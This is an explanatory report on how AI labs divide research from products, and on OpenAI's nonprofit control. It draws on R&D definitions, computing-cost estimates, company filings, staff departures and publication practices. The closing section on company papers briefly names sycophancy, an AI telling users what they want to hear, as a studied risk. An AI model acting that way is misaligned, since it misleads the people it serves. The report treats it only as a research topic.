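# Research, products and nonprofit control at commercial AI companies

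## How AI research becomes a product, and who can own the company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and sell access to them. Each company does the research, trains the models and runs the service that customers pay for. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, is also unusual because a nonprofit parent still controls the business. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and has since restructured twice to bring in investors.

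Are research and product development separate activities in practice? And can a nonprofit parent hold a commercial laboratory to a public mission while the laboratory raises money from investors who expect a return?

The cost of AI development affects both how research becomes a product and who can own the company. Desai and Riedl (2024) write in *Between Copyright and Computer Science* that a university group's work is more or less over once it has published a paper and others have confirmed the results, while a company has to earn back what it spent. They cite estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.3 million in 2020 and training GPT-4 cost $78.4 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Desai and Riedl conclude that once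 a lab takes corporate money, its ability to follow scientific rather than business ethics diminishes "and perhaps vanishes". Their argument rests on incentives, with OpenAI as the main example, and incentives alone do not determine what a given company does.

### What counts as research

Governments that count research spending mostly use the definitions in the OECD's statistical handbook, the *Frascati Manual 2015*, which divides research and development (R and D) into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes, and must also produce some additional knowledge.

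Product development is the whole process from the first idea to the sale, and experimental development is at most one stage of it. Release, which for an AI model means making it available to people outside the company, comes towards the end.

At an AI company, studying why neural networks can handle examples that weren't in their training data is basic research. Looking for a training method that makes models better at long calculations is applied research. Building the next model with that method is experimental development, at least while the builders are unsure it will work. Setting the subscription price is only product development.

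The types of R and D are distinguished by the expected use of the results. This test is hard to apply to a frontier model, because its makers expect both to learn from it and to sell it. The OECD's manual accepts that the same staff in the same unit may do all three types, and that development can feed basic research as well as the reverse. Development ends when the work stops being novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and reproducible. In aerospace, where finished prototypes go through long trials, finding that point takes "engineering judgement". So an AI company whose researchers also work on products is not unusual by the standards of industrial research.

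Calling research and product development separate could mean that different people do them. It could also mean that they have separate budgets, with money and computers set aside for research and off limits to product managers. The OECD expects an R&D project to have a stated purpose and an identifiable source of funds, so a company could pass the budget test even if its researchers and product engineers were the same people.

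Separating research from products could also mean having separate legal entities, with one company doing the research and another selling the results. OpenAI has a nonprofit and a business, but it doesn't divide the work between them this way. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the company created its for-profit arm in 2019 to expand "research and deployment" together.

Or it could mean a formal decision between stages, in which someone with the authority to refuse must approve the next step. The same team might work on the stages before and after the decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Such a checkpoint would fall within research, well before any product exists.

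Which meaning matters depends on the concern. Someone who fears that the pursuit of sales will leave long-term research short of money should look at budgets. For someone worried about a hurried release, whether anyone has the power to stop it matters more than who employs the researchers.

### From experiment to release

Work on a frontier model starts with small experiments, which look like research by any definition. Full-size training is too expensive for guesswork, so researchers try out designs first. Desai and Riedl estimate that it may take 10, 50 or even 100 iterations to find one that works as well as desired.

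The next step is the main training run, or pre-training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

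AI research becomes a product through further training. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described doing this with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

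Developers typically alternate between training and testing a model until it meets their specification. Engineers also build a product around it, with a chat window, filters for harmful content and web access. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with other software.

Staff often use a model before the public does, which can also serve as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. A company then releases a model through an app, through a programming interface that lets other firms build on it, or as a file that anyone can download. After release, the company pays for inference, which means running the trained model to answer customers, and monitors what happens.

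The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, run in sequence from research to internal deployment to external deployment. That is a reasonable way to organize safeguards, but it oversimplifies the work itself, because the stages overlap and information from customers feeds back into earlier stages.

Product use feeds back into development in several ways. Customers' ratings and conversations can be used for further training. Since 2023, OpenAI's default has been that it may train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but not on business customers' data unless they agree. Developers also learn what to fix and test for from the failures users run into. Customers' experience with one model informs the decision to release another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "insights from other deployed models" and monitoring after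 release among the sources for risk assessments.

All of this happens in other industries too. The OECD uses the term "feedback R&D" for the new experimental work that engineers must do when trials of a nearly finished aircraft reveal a problem. Aircraft trials eventually end, though, while a chatbot's users keep supplying research material for as long as the product is on sale.

### The "research preview" of ChatGPT

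OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free service it called a "research preview". The underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished its main training early that year. OpenAI wrote that it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, particularly harmful answers that might come up in ordinary use. It also held a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its programming interface.

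It was also a consumer launch. OpenAI planned to charge for the service later, and by December 4 more than a million people were using it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that a lab cannot learn in private how technology and society will change each other, and that "you just have to see what people are doing". Desai and Riedl, who quote the remark, doubt that the research purpose was real. They think OpenAI's habit of putting models online to see what would happen shows that the company had not thought about the consequences, did not care, or was by then more interested in fees. They point to annualised revenue of $1.6 billion at the end of 2023 and $3.4 billion by the following summer.

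Those figures are weak evidence about motives in November 2022, when the service earned nothing and OpenAI could not have known how popular it would be. But Altman's argument for letting some outsiders use the system does not explain why the number should be unlimited. OpenAI's announcement set no cap on users and no end date, although a planned study would normally have both.

Doctors can distinguish a routine blood test from a programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug, because the second follows a research plan. A single ChatGPT conversation, by contrast, both served a member of the public and supplied OpenAI with a finding, on the same computers and at the same cost. An accountant could truthfully record that cost as either research or customer service.

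### Charities, companies and the form in between

A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to private owners, and in fact it has no owners. It can pay reasonable salaries, save, invest, and own a business whose dividends fund the nonprofit's purpose. If a charity closes, its remaining assets must go to charitable uses, usually through another charity.

The ban keeps founders and insiders from pocketing money meant for the public. It also means that nobody can buy a share in the charity. A charity can take gifts and loans, but anyone who wants a share of the profits has to invest in a company beneath it. Making the case for its own restructuring in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI argued that investors were willing to back it but, at the scale it needed, required "conventional equity".

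That company may be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The table gives the usual rules for each, using Delaware's rules for the PBC because OpenAI chose Delaware law.

| Form | Who appoints the directors | Whom the directors must serve | Who can sue if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable nonprofit | Usually the sitting directors; in some charities, voting members | The charitable purpose | The state attorney general; in some states, fellow directors or members |
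| Ordinary company | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | A balance of shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit | Shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less) |

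The last column matters most for a public mission. A PBC's directors must weigh the public benefit, but only shareholders can sue them for weighing it badly, and most shareholders bought their shares to make money. In practice, the PBC form permits directors to put the mission first more than it requires them to.

OpenAI now writes that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission". In an earlier post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*, it wrote that a PBC must "balance" shareholder, stakeholder and public interests, which is closer to the wording of the statute.

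A company can agree to stricter terms than the default. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the PBC, OpenAI Group. Those directors must also put the mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety and security, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the restructuring.

The charity itself has no shareholders to oversee it, and where its beneficiary is all of humanity, no particular person has standing to complain. American law gives the job to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can demand records, sue directors who misuse charitable assets, ask a court to remove them, and challenge a sale or reorganisation that would give the charity less than fair value. For OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California both have this role, because the nonprofit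 is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California.

Outsiders therefore have to persuade an official to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the consumer group Public Citizen went further and asked for the nonprofit to be dissolved. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter that May that the nonprofit would keep control. The company completed its restructuring in October after nearly a year of talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. An attorney general can get results in such talks that no petitioner could, but can also decline to act, and a petitioner who disagrees can usually do little about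 it.

### What outsiders can see

The public evidence on whether research and products are separate consists of company accounts and computing budgets, records of staff and publications, and developers' disclosures about the models they use internally. Accounts give totals, but the company decides which costs to label as research, and readers rarely learn how it classified computers used for both research and products. Job titles and papers identify researchers but don't show how they spend their time, and a company can choose not to publish the work that matters most to its products. Internal use is even harder to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies it as an area where outsiders know especially little, while accepting that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets.

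Companies probably have much of the missing evidence in their internal records. The OECD expects a business to protect its results by secrecy or other means, but also to record its methods and findings for its own researchers. An auditor with access to those records could answer questions whose answers outsiders can only infer.

At a company under nonprofit control, charters, share terms and agreements with attorneys general establish who holds which powers. Board minutes would show whether anyone uses those powers, but they are private. The information that becomes public usually comes from lawsuits, leaks and open crises, which are a poor sample. Neither a board that quietly talks its executives out of a bad release nor one that never tries leaves a public trace.

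## What company accounts and computing budgets show

Computing makes up roughly half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending, so a lab that kept separate budgets for research and products would have to divide its computing between them. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, made the best-known outside estimate of the split. It estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D and about $2 billion on inference.

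Epoch AI based its estimate on articles in The Information and The New York Times, whose reporters had seen documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The documents listed the year's computing costs as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the figure and added it to the training cost. It combined the two because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

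The R&D computing estimate depends on the assumption that OpenAI spread the cost over two years. If it used three years, the same entry would represent $3 billion of research, and R&D computing would come to $6 billion. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were also still forecasts when OpenAI wrote the documents. Epoch AI warns against treating the documents' figures as completely reliable, though they are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported losses.

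The estimate leaves out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a guess that counting them would add around 25% to OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025, and 50% at most. On the 2024 figures, R&D took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's own computing. If Microsoft was already adding 25% that year, R&D took less than 60% of all the computing used to build and run OpenAI's models.

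### Where the research computing goes

Epoch AI also estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs, the runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Seventy thousand chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $400 million. For other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, it estimated the number of calculations used in training and converted that into chip time. It put the total for all final runs at roughly $500 million.

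The calculation covered only one company in one year, so the result might have been a fluke. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these disclosures to repeat the calculation.

| Company | R&D computing | Period | Share spent on final training runs |
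|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the Chinese companies are more certain than OpenAI's, but the shares spent on final training runs are still estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a range from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other firms, so it may understate R&D spending and overstate the share spent on final runs. Final runs would also make up a larger share of calculations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does.

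Despite these uncertainties, the finding that final training runs use a minority of R&D computing seems reliable. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models the company never releases. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier could copy what worked and avoid much of this expense, but they can't tell from data on three companies whether that happens.

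Much of the other 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing may have gone to derisking runs, the developers' term for the small trials that come before a full-size run. Customers never use the models these trials produce, but the trials are meant to make the next model work. Epoch AI's figures don't separate these trials from experiments run out of curiosity about how neural networks learn, so the 90% shouldn't be counted as research apart from products.

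### What American accounts mean by research

The Financial Accounting Standards Board defines "research and development" for American company accounts. Research is a planned search for new knowledge that the company hopes will be useful in a new or significantly better product, service or process. Development turns that knowledge into a plan or design, and includes building and testing prototypes. Routine changes to an existing product don't count, even if they improve it, and neither does adapting a product to one customer's needs in the ordinary course of business.

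This definition more or less assumes a commercial purpose. Unlike the OECD's handbook, American accounts don't separate basic research from other R&D. A company must disclose its total R&D expense but doesn't have to split it between research and development. With some exceptions, it must also record the whole amount as an expense in the year it does the work.

Cost of revenue is the cost of supplying what the company sold. At an AI company, a large part of it is inference for paying customers.

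Some work on models is easy to classify in a company's accounts. Training a successor to the model on sale is development, and answering a subscriber's question is a cost of revenue. Retraining a chatbot slightly every few weeks to deal with complaints is harder to classify, because the company's accountants have to decide when a series of small corrections has become a significant improvement.

### Anthropic's share-sale filing

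On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later. The annual accounts in the filing are audited, but the 2026 figures are not.

Anthropic reported spending $8.945 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone, the total was $9.863 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, notes that the total includes spending on things other than serving customers. Subtracting it from revenue therefore doesn't show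 what Anthropic earns on each answer it sells.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, and computing made up about 53% of them. The computing total also does not show how much was for research, because a company could report the same total whether it used most of its chips for experiments or for customers.

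Based on reporting in The Information, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. The inference figure is 60% of a projected $4.5 billion in revenue, because Epoch AI assumed that everything outside Anthropic's 40% gross margin went to inference. Anthropic's filing reports $4.381 billion in computing costs for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is plausible, given that Anthropic spent around $3.4 billion in the following quarter. This is a rough check on the total and doesn't test the split between training and inference.

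Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, criticize other omissions. Anthropic does not report how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) it handled for customers, its revenue and cost per token, or how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use. They point out that American oil and gas producers must publish their output and average production costs under common definitions, and they want AI companies to do the same. Token counts would help investors most, but outsiders could also use them to estimate independently how much computing went to customers.

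A lab's reported costs can also change when it obtains its computers in a different way. Until recently Anthropic mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules treat such leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. An outsider comparing two years of accounts could mistake the effect of this accounting difference for a change in how much computing Anthropic was doing.

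Prices also complicate the comparison. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and that Anthropic's is close to $40 billion annualized, up from $433 million in 2023. But $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for short-term contracts, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable computing under its long-term contracts. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. None of these totals separates spending on research from spending on serving customers.

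### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It filed for a share sale on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic's first filing, according to PitchBook (2026). By late October, observers expected the sale in 2027, as Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter *AI*.

The most detailed figures come from leaked audited documents, which Zitron reported on in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times had independently verified. OpenAI's R&D expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and its cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

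The leaked 2024 figures are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. R&D computing of $5 billion would leave $2.8 billion of the $7.81 billion R&D expense for researchers' pay and other costs, and inference of $1.8 billion fits within the cost of revenue. If OpenAI had spread its research computing over four years instead of two, computing would have taken $7 billion of the R&D expense, leaving implausibly little for staff. The figures don't prove the estimate, but they make the much higher totals unlikely.

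The documents also show how OpenAI classified its 2025 payments to Microsoft, then its main supplier of computing. It recorded $10.59 billion as R&D, $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, $527 million as sales and marketing, and $42 million as administration. Zitron thinks the R&D payments were most likely for training models. These are the closest public figures to OpenAI's own breakdown of its computing costs, but they may include other Microsoft products and they exclude payments to other suppliers.

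The documents, as reported, don't include the rule OpenAI used to make the division. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg wrote in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that the company attributed much of its cash spending in the first half of 2025 to R&D costs "for developing artificial intelligence and for running ChatGPT". The wording may be loose, since the full-year accounts list cost of revenue separately. If it is accurate, some of what OpenAI calls R&D is the cost of running ChatGPT, its main product.

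### An example with $10 million of computing

Suppose a lab rents chips for $10 million a month and uses the same chips to run an experiment, improve a model it already sells and serve customers.

| Use of the chips | March | April | Heading in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on a new training method, with no product planned | $5 million | $1 million | R&D |
| Training a much better version of the model on sale | $1 million | $5 million | R&D |
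| Answering paying customers | $4 million | $4 million | Cost of revenue |

The lab reports $6 million of R&D and $4 million of cost of revenue in both March and April. Its accounts therefore don't show that, between those months, it cut its long-term research by 80% and gave the chips to the product team. If the lab published only a single figure for computing, readers would see $10 million and couldn't tell how much went to each of the three uses.

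Now suppose the lab spends $1 million in a month renting chips to serve customers at busy times, and lets researchers run experiments on them for half the hours. It could charge the whole $1 million to cost of revenue, because it rented the chips for customers. Or it could split the cost by hours of use, which would move $500,000 into R&D. Both rules are defensible, but the second makes the lab look more devoted to research even though the chips do the same work.

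Dividing spending into training and inference doesn't separate research from products either. Researchers run finished models to produce artificial training data, so some inference is R&D. When a lab trains on a customer's conversation, the cost of generating the original answer stays in cost of revenue, even though the answer is now used for research.

### What a large research budget can show

A large R&D expense shows that a company is doing more than selling its existing products. OpenAI spent more on R&D than it earned in revenue in both 2024 and 2025, and it would have had no reason to spend so much if it only wanted to run ChatGPT.

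Company accounts and computing budgets reveal much less about whether research is separate from product development. Most of the money could be going into the next product and still count as R&D under the accounting definition. The accounts therefore can't settle whether long-term research takes most of OpenAI's computing, as the company states. If its computing in 2025 was divided as its Microsoft payments were, R&D took about 62% of it, and long-term research would have needed about four-fifths of that share to reach half of the total. That is possible, given how much R&D computing goes to experiments, but it depends on how many of those experiments were preparation for the next release.

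Accounts also can't show who controls the chips. For the purposes of long-term work, a research budget is separate if product managers can't take it when they run short. A lab's internal records of which teams gave up chips during a month when customer demand jumped would show whether they can.

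## What staff, company organisation and publication records show

OpenAI gives its researchers and engineers the same job title, "member of the technical staff". Bob McGrew, the company's former head of research, explained why in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He believes the idea came from Greg Brockman. Many of OpenAI's founders had worked at Google Brain, where people with PhDs did the research while software engineers handled the data and wrote the code. McGrew thinks this made the research worse, because researchers didn't feel free to write code and so didn't fully understand their own systems. His counterexample is Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most successful researchers, who has no PhD and wrote his own programs for collecting data.

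The shared title at OpenAI removed a barrier between people who have ideas and people who write code. A lab that sold nothing would still need both, so the title doesn't show that research and products are one activity at OpenAI. It also makes the staff harder to study from outside, because OpenAI's job titles don't show who is a researcher.

McGrew's account of how models get their personalities is better evidence of overlap. He describes turning a description of how a model should behave into an appealing personality as a "very hard research problem". But he says the people he credits with crafting these personalities, such as Joanne Jang at OpenAI and Amanda Askell at Anthropic, are not research practitioners, and some are product managers. So the research at this step uses a judgement about what users will like.

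He also remembers work that had no commercial purpose. OpenAI spent years teaching a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube as a demonstration of machine learning, and some of the ideas later contributed to its language models.

### Research groups at Meta and Google

In 2013 Meta set up a separate laboratory, now called Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), under Yann LeCun, who brought in methods he had learned at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Small teams could work on ideas that might fail. In May 2025 CNBC described the laboratory's decline in an article that Newsio reprinted as *AI research takes a backseat to profits*.

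After Meta began cutting 21,000 jobs in late 2022, it told FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams. In 2024 Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, took charge of FAIR. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that the GenAI group, which built Meta's Llama models and its digital assistant, then drew computing resources and staff away from FAIR. Research unrelated to Meta's main business, such as using AI to improve drug therapies, lost priority. Meta replied that its commitment to FAIR "remains strong".

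FAIR kept its name and its own head throughout, but if CNBC's sources are right, it could not keep its computers when a product group wanted them. In that case, an organisation chart would have been misleading, because it would still have shown a separate research laboratory. Later in 2025 Meta put its product teams and FAIR into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun left to start his own company.

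Google merged Brain into DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. DeepMind had been closer to a pure research organisation, and after the merger it also became responsible for the Gemini models that Google sells.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, tried to avoid the conflict between research and products by starting a company with no product. When he and two partners launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. In November 2025, Sutskever told an interviewer that the plan might change if the work took too long, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI in use. A company without customers still needs investors, who can lose patience.

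### The competition for computing at OpenAI

Ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times in February 2026 that the company was moving resources away from experimental work and towards the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. OpenAI's researchers, like those at other large technology companies, must apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little computing to test their ideas, and one former senior employee said they felt like a "second-class citizen".

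Competition had intensified by then. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests, and in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing and investment, and that staff had started hundreds of projects on questions "beyond any single product". He added that using models in the real world improved the research by speeding up feedback.

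Part of this disagreement is about what to call work on language models. An experiment that improves a model's reasoning may improve ChatGPT and also advance Chen's stated long-term goal, an automated researcher. Chen can count it as foundational research, while a colleague who works on something else sees more computers going to the chatbot. Not all of the complaints concern research. People familiar with the matter said the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, but these are products too, so this complaint is partly that one product took resources from another.

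The best-documented case is that of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who joined OpenAI in 2019, worked on o1, its first reasoning model, and left in January 2026. Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, in which models keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a standoff with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

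If Pachocki's objection was scientific, any research director with a limited budget might have made the same decision. Tworek gave a broader explanation in a podcast interview, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He said that risky fundamental research was no longer possible at a company where measures such as user growth came first. He argued that all the major labs were improving the same technology, and that they paid researchers so much that researchers preferred quick successes to bets that might cost them their jobs.

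Tworek also complained that teams had fixed responsibilities, which made research across teams difficult. The shared job title evidently hadn't prevented that.

### Later departures in 2026

Senior staff continued to leave OpenAI as it prepared to sell shares. At least 11 left between April and mid-July, according to 智东西's Chinese news article *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). They included the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, and the head of OpenAI for Science, Kevin Weil. By then the company had scaled back or closed projects in video generation, hardware and science, while putting more into sales to businesses.

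Brockman told CNBC that the departures were not very unusual and that OpenAI's simply received closer scrutiny, according to the Korean report *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* (정, 2026). He has a point, since a count of resignations means little without the usual rate at similar companies. The people who left that summer also included OpenAI's chief revenue officer and the head of its data-centre construction, who are unlikely to have left because of a turn towards sales. The closed projects are stronger evidence than the resignations because they fit what the ten employees had described in February and don't depend on anyone's stated reasons for leaving.

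In 2023 OpenAI made a rare public promise about a research budget, pledging 20% of its computing to a new Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web lists two more teams that OpenAI later disbanded, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

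Disbanding a team ends any budget set aside in its name, but its members may continue the same research elsewhere in the company.

### The dispute over economic research

When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he wrote in a farewell message that his team felt a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises WIRED's reporting on the dispute. Other insiders told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and that it preferred positive findings, such as one that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

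OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits. His reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a larger team can still have trouble publishing unwelcome results.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, came closer to answering it in an internal message. He didn't think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but he wrote that the company was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. The message is more useful than the public statement because Kwon was writing to colleagues rather than trying to persuade the press. It implies that selling AI affects how OpenAI handles research about AI.

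Others had complained earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who led policy research until October 2024, gave a milder account in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons for leaving, but also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

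### How far to trust each side

People who leave over strategy have often lost an argument inside the company. Tworek wanted resources for an approach that the chief scientist thought less promising. Andrea Vallone, another researcher in the Financial Times article, left for Anthropic, a competitor. Former employees also know much more about their own team's rejected requests than about the company's total spending. Reporters seldom hear from researchers who got the computers they asked for.

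Some of the ten, though, still worked at OpenAI and took a risk by talking. And people who leave a company do not always criticise it. Joelle Pineau, who resigned as head of FAIR while former colleagues were describing its decline, said Meta's support for exploratory research was still strong.

Unlike the employees, OpenAI's executives know the totals, but they also have shares to sell. They defined the category "long-term, foundational research" themselves, and it appears in no published accounts. Chen could have supported his claim with figures but gave none.

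Chen spoke about the whole budget and the employees spoke about particular requests, so both accounts could be right. OpenAI probably spends heavily on uncertain research, mostly on language models, and researchers with other ideas probably struggle to get computing power. Either way, researchers must ask executives who also have to worry about ChatGPT, so their budget isn't protected.

### When companies publish

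Google used to publish AI research freely. Its researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper, and OpenAI used that design to build ChatGPT. In early 2023, Google began letting researchers publish findings only after it had had a chance to use them in products, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

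The policy leaves researchers free to choose their subjects, but product plans determine when Google publishes the results. Google could in principle publish findings with no commercial use at once but has to delay commercially valuable ones, so its recent papers may make its research look less commercial than it is.

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had introduced stricter vetting of papers before publication. At OpenAI, McGrew would read academic papers and recognise discoveries his staff had made long before.

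AI companies keep research secret for safety and legal reasons as well as competitive ones. Sutskever said in 2023, while still at OpenAI, that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A paper that describes training data may also help a copyright holder sue. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these reasons explains an unpublished result.

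### What company papers cover

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They divided credit for joint papers proportionally among the institutions. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight categories. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear).

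Companies' safety research concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with the risks covered by the keyword search, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' research priorities.

The totals don't show the large differences between topics. Each rate below is the study's count divided by the number of generative AI papers in that group, 3,578 for the universities and 1,527 for the companies.

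| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University rate per 1,000 | Company rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

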